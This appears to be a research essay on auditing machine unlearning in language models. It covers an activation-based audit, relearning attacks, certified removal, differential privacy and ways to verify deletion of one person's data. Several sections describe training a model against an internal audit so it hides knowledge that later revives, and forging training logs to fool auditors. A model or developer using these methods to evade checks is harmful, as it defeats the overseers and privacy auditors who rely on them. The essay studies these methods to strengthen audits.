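*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an internal measure tied to people's identities can predict the recovery of forgotten data. Its audit, J-Access, looks for a forgotten person's name in the model's activations when a question refers to the person without naming them. It doesn't use SAE features.

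For Velde, the question might be who wrote a certain guide to mosses. The auditor takes activations from the middle and later layers and uses the Jacobian lens to estimate which words they would lead to if the rest of the model processed them. The lens is a table of how a small change in an earlier activation affects a later one, averaged over ordinary text. The model's vocabulary table then turns the result into a ranking of tokens. The question counts as a hit if any part of Velde's name is among the top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions.

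The audit leaves out questions where the model gives the name in its answer, because an output test would already catch those. It then places the hit rate on a scale between two reference models:

J-Access = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

Suppose Velde's name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in a model retrained without the forgotten people, and 45% in the unlearned model. The score is (45 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.70. A score of 1 means the unlearned model matches the original, and 0 means it matches the retrained one.

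Song and colleagues applied the audit to 398 public models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors with eight different methods. In 85% of them, the unlearned names appeared more often than in the retrained model, and the median score was 0.69. The signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen, so the type of question alone did not explain it. The signal also broadly agreed with UDS, a separate measure that copies activations between models to estimate how deeply unlearning has removed the knowledge.

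### What the reading could forecast

They then ran relearning attacks on some of these models. They trained each model on questions and answers about some forgotten authors and tested it on others. They counted a fact as revived if the model's score on it rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. They then subtracted the retrained model's share of revived facts after the same attack from each model's share, as in the hypothetical test on Velde.

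The table gives the rank correlation between J-Access before the attack and what happened afterwards.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess share of facts revived, all attacked models | +0.35 |
| The same, comparing only models unlearned with the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, looking for words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Excess share revived, only models that passed an output test | +0.18 |
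| Number of steps needed to recover | −0.70 |

Models with higher scores recovered more facts in fewer steps. The broader reading, which also looked for words from the answers, predicted recovery much better than looking for names alone. This makes sense because a model could connect a moss guide with Velde's name without storing her address.

But the forecast was weakest for the models that had passed an output test, and an auditor most needs an internal check for those models.

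The audit also barely predicted which individual facts would revive. Given one fact that later revived and one that did not, the reading ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, and the broader version did so 55.5% of the time. The probability that the model gave to the answer before the attack was a slightly better predictor, at 58.2%.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts instead of erasing each one. Relearning reopens the route, and which facts come back then depends mostly on the attack. If so, an internal reading can measure a model's general weakness but can't be used to predict whether Velde's phone number will return. Their results cover whole models and single facts, but not the intermediate case of all the facts about one person. A reading averaged over that set might do better than a reading for one fact.

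### Training against the reading

The last experiment tested what happens when developers train a model to score well on the audit. Song and colleagues added a penalty to the unlearning loss for every sign of the forgotten names in the activations. They tried two penalty strengths and ran each setting three times. The table compares the results with models from ordinary methods, which they grouped by depth of unlearning as measured by UDS (1 is deepest).

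| Model | J-Access | UDS | Share of facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Weaker penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Stronger penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient Difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient Difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The penalty lowered the J-Access score but did not make the knowledge harder to recover. More facts came back after relearning, while UDS barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that training hid the knowledge from the audit. Each setting had only three runs, so the increase in recovery is less certain than the lack of a decrease.

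Nobody had trained the models in the other rows against J-Access, and those with very low scores recovered hardly anything. A low internal score can therefore be informative, as long as the developers weren't trying to achieve it.

That is a serious problem for methods that train a model against selected features, such as those of Ashuach and colleagues and of Yamashita and colleagues. If a company used either method and then cited the inactivity of those same features as evidence of unlearning, its model would be in the same position as Song and colleagues' penalised models.

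### Does a silent feature predict resistance?

No published study seems to have tested whether relearning exposes data that person-specific features no longer show. The closest work on features is *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which removes a concept's features from the model's weights. The researchers then fine-tuned a Gemma model on text related to the concept, leaving out the answers to the test questions. Accuracy on those questions returned to 51.5%, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method. Removing the features thus made relearning harder, but much of the knowledge still came back.

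For run-time filters, the answer is clearly no, because switching the filter off brings the information back without any training.

For methods that change the weights, a feature that no longer activates is at best weak evidence that relearning will fail. J-Access searches many layers for any sign of a name, so it is broader than a single feature, but it still could not predict which facts would return. A feature can also stop activating for reasons unrelated to unlearning, such as absorption.

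Researchers could test this directly on TOFU. They would find features for each forgotten author, unlearn the authors with methods that don't use those features, and record which features stop activating. They would then have the model relearn some of the authors and check whether it recovers less about the remaining authors whose features stopped activating than about those whose features are still active. Unlike J-Access's forecasts for whole models, the result would apply to individual people.

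## What would it take to certify that a person's data is gone?

A model that resists one relearning attack may still fail against another, so a certificate needs a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks someone has tried. The four main ways to give such a guarantee are retraining, sharded training, certified removal and differential privacy.

### Retraining and replay

Retraining without Nora Velde's records gives an exact guarantee for the records the company found. Developers could in principle retrain any language model this way, but they could not do it for every request.

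*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that repeats only part of the training. While training a model, the company logs which texts it uses at each step, along with random seeds and other settings, and regularly saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint). When Velde asks for erasure, the company returns to the last checkpoint saved before it trained on her data and repeats the later steps, replacing her texts with blanks that don't affect the weights. In tests on three language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, this reproduced every weight of a separate run that ignored the same texts.

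The log has to exist from the start. These experiments covered only further training of models that other developers had already pretrained, so the method could not have removed anything from the pretraining data. It may not save much work either. If a model sees *m* of a person's texts at random points in training, the company can expect to repeat a share of about

m / (m + 1)

That is half of the training for one text and 95% for 20.

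*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces the amount of retraining by dividing the data before training. Its method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data and combines the models' outputs. The models never exchange updates, so Velde's article can influence only one of them. With 20 shards, the company can remove the article by retraining at most a twentieth of the system, and the result is as exact as full retraining.

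But 20 pages about Velde, distributed at random, would end up in about 13 of the 20 shards. The company could put them all in one shard only if it recognised them as hers before training. Each model also learns from less data, and *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that SISA must be combined with other techniques to limit the loss of accuracy on complex tasks. For large language models, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats SISA-style training as future work. Abdullah X describes versions that split up only the data for small add-on modules, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

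### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a small, bounded difference from a model retrained without the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) proved such a bound, expressed in ε and δ, for linear classifiers with a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and removing a record moves the bottom slightly. The method estimates this shift and adjusts the weights to match, and random noise hides the remaining error.

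A neural network's loss has many separate minima, so it isn't convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a similar method on an image classifier with such a loss. The method's proof is sound for convex losses, but it didn't apply to this model. In their audit, ε had to be at least 142.5, a worse result than for any of the methods that had no proof.

Some newer proofs cover neural networks. One method, noisy fine-tuning, limits the size of the weights and adds noise while training further on the retained data. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that this method cannot guarantee both good performance and fewer steps than retraining, because its guarantee holds for any starting model, including one with random weights. If it guaranteed a good model within 1,000 steps, it would have to guarantee roughly the same from random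 weights, using only the retained data, which would amount to retraining in 1,000 steps.

Nobody seems to have certified the removal of one person's pretraining data from a large language model. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, certified methods typically need more than the forget set or place conditions on how the model was originally trained. Most practical methods for large language models do neither.

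### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each record's influence before anyone asks for erasure. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that differential privacy uses the same inequalities as certified removal but applies them to training on any two datasets that differ by one record. Developers achieve it by capping each example's contribution to an update and adding noise.

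Google has trained a language model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) has 1 billion parameters and guarantees an ε of at most 2, with a tiny δ, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If Velde's article fits into one sequence, including it can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. For a person with ten sequences, the limit rises to about 485 million times, which is no protection in practice. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

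The model may protect people better than this worst case suggests. Google's researchers gave it the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But the private model answered only 11% of the questions in a trivia test, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 40%. Developers also can't add the guarantee later, because private fine-tuning does not remove what a model memorised in pretraining.

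### Can the weights prove anything?

All four guarantees are about a procedure. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unavoidable, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given record.

Each training step averages the weight changes that several texts would each produce. Suppose Velde's article would change a weight by 3 and another text would change it by 1, for an average of 2. Two other texts that would change it by 2.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so the company could have taken the same step without the article. In a real model, the averages have to match across all the weights at once, and the match is usually only approximate.

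Thudi and colleagues consider a company that offers its training log as proof of retraining. An auditor repeats the logged steps and checks that each leads to the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. A dishonest company could keep its old model and, in the logged steps that used Velde's article, replace the article with texts that have nearly the same effect. The forged log would pass the audit even though the model hasn't changed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that outsiders must be able to check that the company ran it.

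Forging seems to be harder than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing attacks leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so an auditor with a strict tolerance would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that suitable replacement data are extremely rare. Under its assumptions, the bound on the volume of such data is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d is 12 and r is 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. A company could still search for replacements, but they would probably look unusual.

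Both replies make logs more trustworthy, but neither lets an auditor determine a model's history from its finished weights, so Thudi and colleagues' argument still holds on that point.

A company that doesn't want to show its log can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such proofs for unlearning and adds defences against two known forging attacks. But these proofs cannot show that the company's list of Velde's records was complete.

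### What the person cares about

Velde could reply that she doesn't care about the training log. Even if the company retrains honestly and follows the procedure flawlessly, the chatbot may still give out her address because a club newsletter containing it was left in the training data. A forged log would deceive her, but her address would be safe as long as nobody could get anything about her from the model.

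*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular records, from "unlearning", which removes a whole concept or behaviour. It classes privacy requests as untraining, although what Velde wants sounds more like unlearning. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every training example of the concept, so a thorough search for her records would serve both.

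Some researchers would certify a model's outputs instead of its training history. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable. It proposes a statistical test of whether the outputs are independent of the information to be removed. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also describes certifying particular functions of a complex model as more tractable than certifying the whole model.

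Velde's reply is persuasive about what matters to her, and European regulators also ask what people could reasonably extract from a model. But a claim about the final model is hard to prove because it has to cover every way of extracting her data. Evidence about the procedure helps because it does not require guessing which attack someone will try.

### Could silent features support a certificate?

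A certificate needs a specific claim. The claim that Velde's feature does not activate applies only to one dictionary, one layer, one threshold and one set of texts. Even a model retrained without her data might not meet that standard, so a better claim would be that the feature responds no more strongly than it does in such retrained models. An auditor could test that, but it would still be a claim about the feature rather than about her data.

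To treat an inactive feature as evidence that a person's data is gone, the auditor needs to know how often the feature stays inactive when the model still holds information about that person. No published study seems to have measured this error rate. Researchers could estimate it by training models on many invented people, leaving known facts in place, and counting how often the features fail to activate. But the result might not apply to a different model, or to someone who appears in only a few texts.

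The check would also have to be complete, but a feature covers only one direction in one layer, and feature absorption can hide information even there.

A company might also train its model to pass the test, as Song and colleagues did in their experiment with J-Access. Keeping the choice of features secret would make this harder, but a company could train its own SAEs and suppress the features most likely to be tested.

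A model's provider could show the auditor a different model from the one it offers the public. Abdullah X's system records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, which would expose a swap. But someone who controls both the model and the recorded hash could replace both, so the auditor has to keep a separate copy of the hash and check it against the model in use.

Features do better on access. The auditor needs a model's activations, which a public chatbot does not provide, but reading them takes little computing. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit needs 50 rounds of training and unlearning for calibration and at least 10 more to test a method, so it is feasible only for small models. Features also require no preparation by the person. Xue and colleagues describe some verification methods that rely on data someone planted before training, which Velde had no chance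 to do.

### What 300 clean answers prove

Output tests can have a known error rate, within limits. Suppose an auditor draws 300 questions about Velde independently from a large pool, and none of the answers reveals anything. If the true leak rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million questions.

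A 1% leak rate could still matter. If users asked a popular chatbot 10,000 such questions, it could reveal her data 100 times.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question in the pool. An auditor can't use 300 direct questions to establish how the model responds to prompts that supply most of her biography, or how it behaves after further training. An attacker will look for the prompts that work best instead of drawing them at random. The questions also have to be independent. If the 300 are rewordings of ten questions and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the auditor effectively has ten results, and the limit rises to 26%.

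Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A model that leaks 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-question test. If the company can retry with new questions, the model has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The auditor should therefore report every attempt.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every leak. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) allows for mistakes by the software that detects forbidden content. In its worked example, the allowances for detection errors and limited samples add up to 0.311, so even a test that found no failures could only show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 31%.

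The main difficulty with features is that they may miss data that remain. If Velde's feature does not activate on any of 300 texts, the auditor can conclude that it activates on fewer than about 1% of such texts. If the feature independently detects only half of the cases in which her data remain, the upper limit on those cases doubles to about 2%. If another feature has completely absorbed it, the 300 readings set no upper limit.

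### The data an auditor has to keep

To check whether a model retains Velde's address, an auditor needs the address. Training a probe or an SAE to recognise her takes many more texts about her, and the resulting detector can also identify her in other people's data. Somebody therefore has to keep information about Velde to prove that the company no longer has it.

Replay creates a similar problem. Abdullah X warns that the log's text identifiers may themselves reveal who someone is, and suggests replacing them with pseudonyms that depend on a secret key. The key is needed because anyone could recover a ten-digit phone number from an ordinary hash by trying all 10 billion possibilities.

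Velde could keep the questions and answers herself and lend them to the auditor for each test. Or an independent auditor could delete them, along with any detector, after the audit. Deleting them is better for her privacy, but then nobody can run the same test on the company's next model, which may learn about her from a page the search missed.

Even perfect retraining can expose people. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, note that someone with the model versions from before and after a deletion can compare them to learn about the deleted record. Deletion can also harm people who never asked to have their data deleted. Suppose a service has five users, aged 31, 40, 52, 60 and 71, and publishes their median age, 52. If the 71-year-old leaves and the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, the new figure is 40, another user's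 age.

Cohen and colleagues also construct a task in which an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one by one. Their examples are simple statistics, so it is unclear how serious the problem is for language models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* extends certification to the whole sequence of models that a company releases. But it still compares them with a sequence of retrained models, so it permits any leak that the retrained sequence would also have. A company could make comparisons between successive models less revealing by handling many people's deletion requests in one update.

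### A combined audit

No single kind of evidence would be enough for Velde, but an auditor could combine several in this order:

1. Agree on the claim, the tests and the pass marks before unlearning starts. The company then cannot pick the most favourable results afterwards.
2. Search the training data for everything about Velde, including copies and descriptions that don't name her, and let her check the list. Every later comparison depends on this search.
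3. Run all the tests on the original model, and drop any that cannot detect her data there.
4. Have the company unlearn her data without using the auditor's features or probes, and verify the procedure from a log or a cryptographic proof. This shows that the company did what it promised.
5. Ask direct and indirect questions, and run membership inference on all her records together. The questions measure the harm she is most worried about and put a limit on the leak rate.
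6. Compare features and linear probes with the same readings in models trained without her data. This can expose information that the answers hide.
7. Train a copy of the model on other people's forgotten facts, and check whether facts about Velde return faster than in a model that never had them. This can expose suppression that the earlier tests missed.
8. Record the model's hash, the tests and their error limits, then delete the test material or place it under independent control. This ties the result to one model and protects her data.

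The reference models are the most expensive part. Smaller models and matched invented people are cheaper substitutes, but they provide weaker evidence. For example, a small model may not memorise what a large one does.

The auditor also can't multiply the tests' error rates to get the combined error rate. Suppose that output, internal and relearning tests each miss 20% of failed erasures. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.8%. But the tests can share a blind spot, such as a page that the search overlooked. If a shared blind spot accounts for 10% of failed erasures, the combined audit will miss at least 10%, however many tests with the same blind spot the auditor adds.

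The types of evidence differ in what a good result would support and in what the auditor needs:

| Evidence | What a good result supports | Error rate | Main gap | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified retraining, replay or SISA | The listed records did not influence the model | None, if the verification is sound | Records that nobody found | A training log or cryptographic proof |
| Certified removal | Any remaining influence is within ε and δ | Proved | Assumptions that may fail for large networks | The algorithm and proof that the company ran it |
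| Differential privacy | Each record had limited influence from the start | Proved, usually per record | People with many records | The training procedure and proof that the company followed it |
| Questions to the model | Leaks are rare for that kind of question | Measurable by sampling | Other prompts and further training | A chatbot |
| Membership inference | The test cannot detect the records' influence | Measurable with reference models | Traces too weak for the test | Output probabilities and reference models |
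| Person-specific features | The features respond as they do in a model trained without the data | Not yet measured | Absorption, and training against the test | Activations and reference models |
| Relearning tests | Brief training of the kind tried does not restore the facts | Measurable, but with few facts per person | Other attacks | A copy of the weights and a control model |
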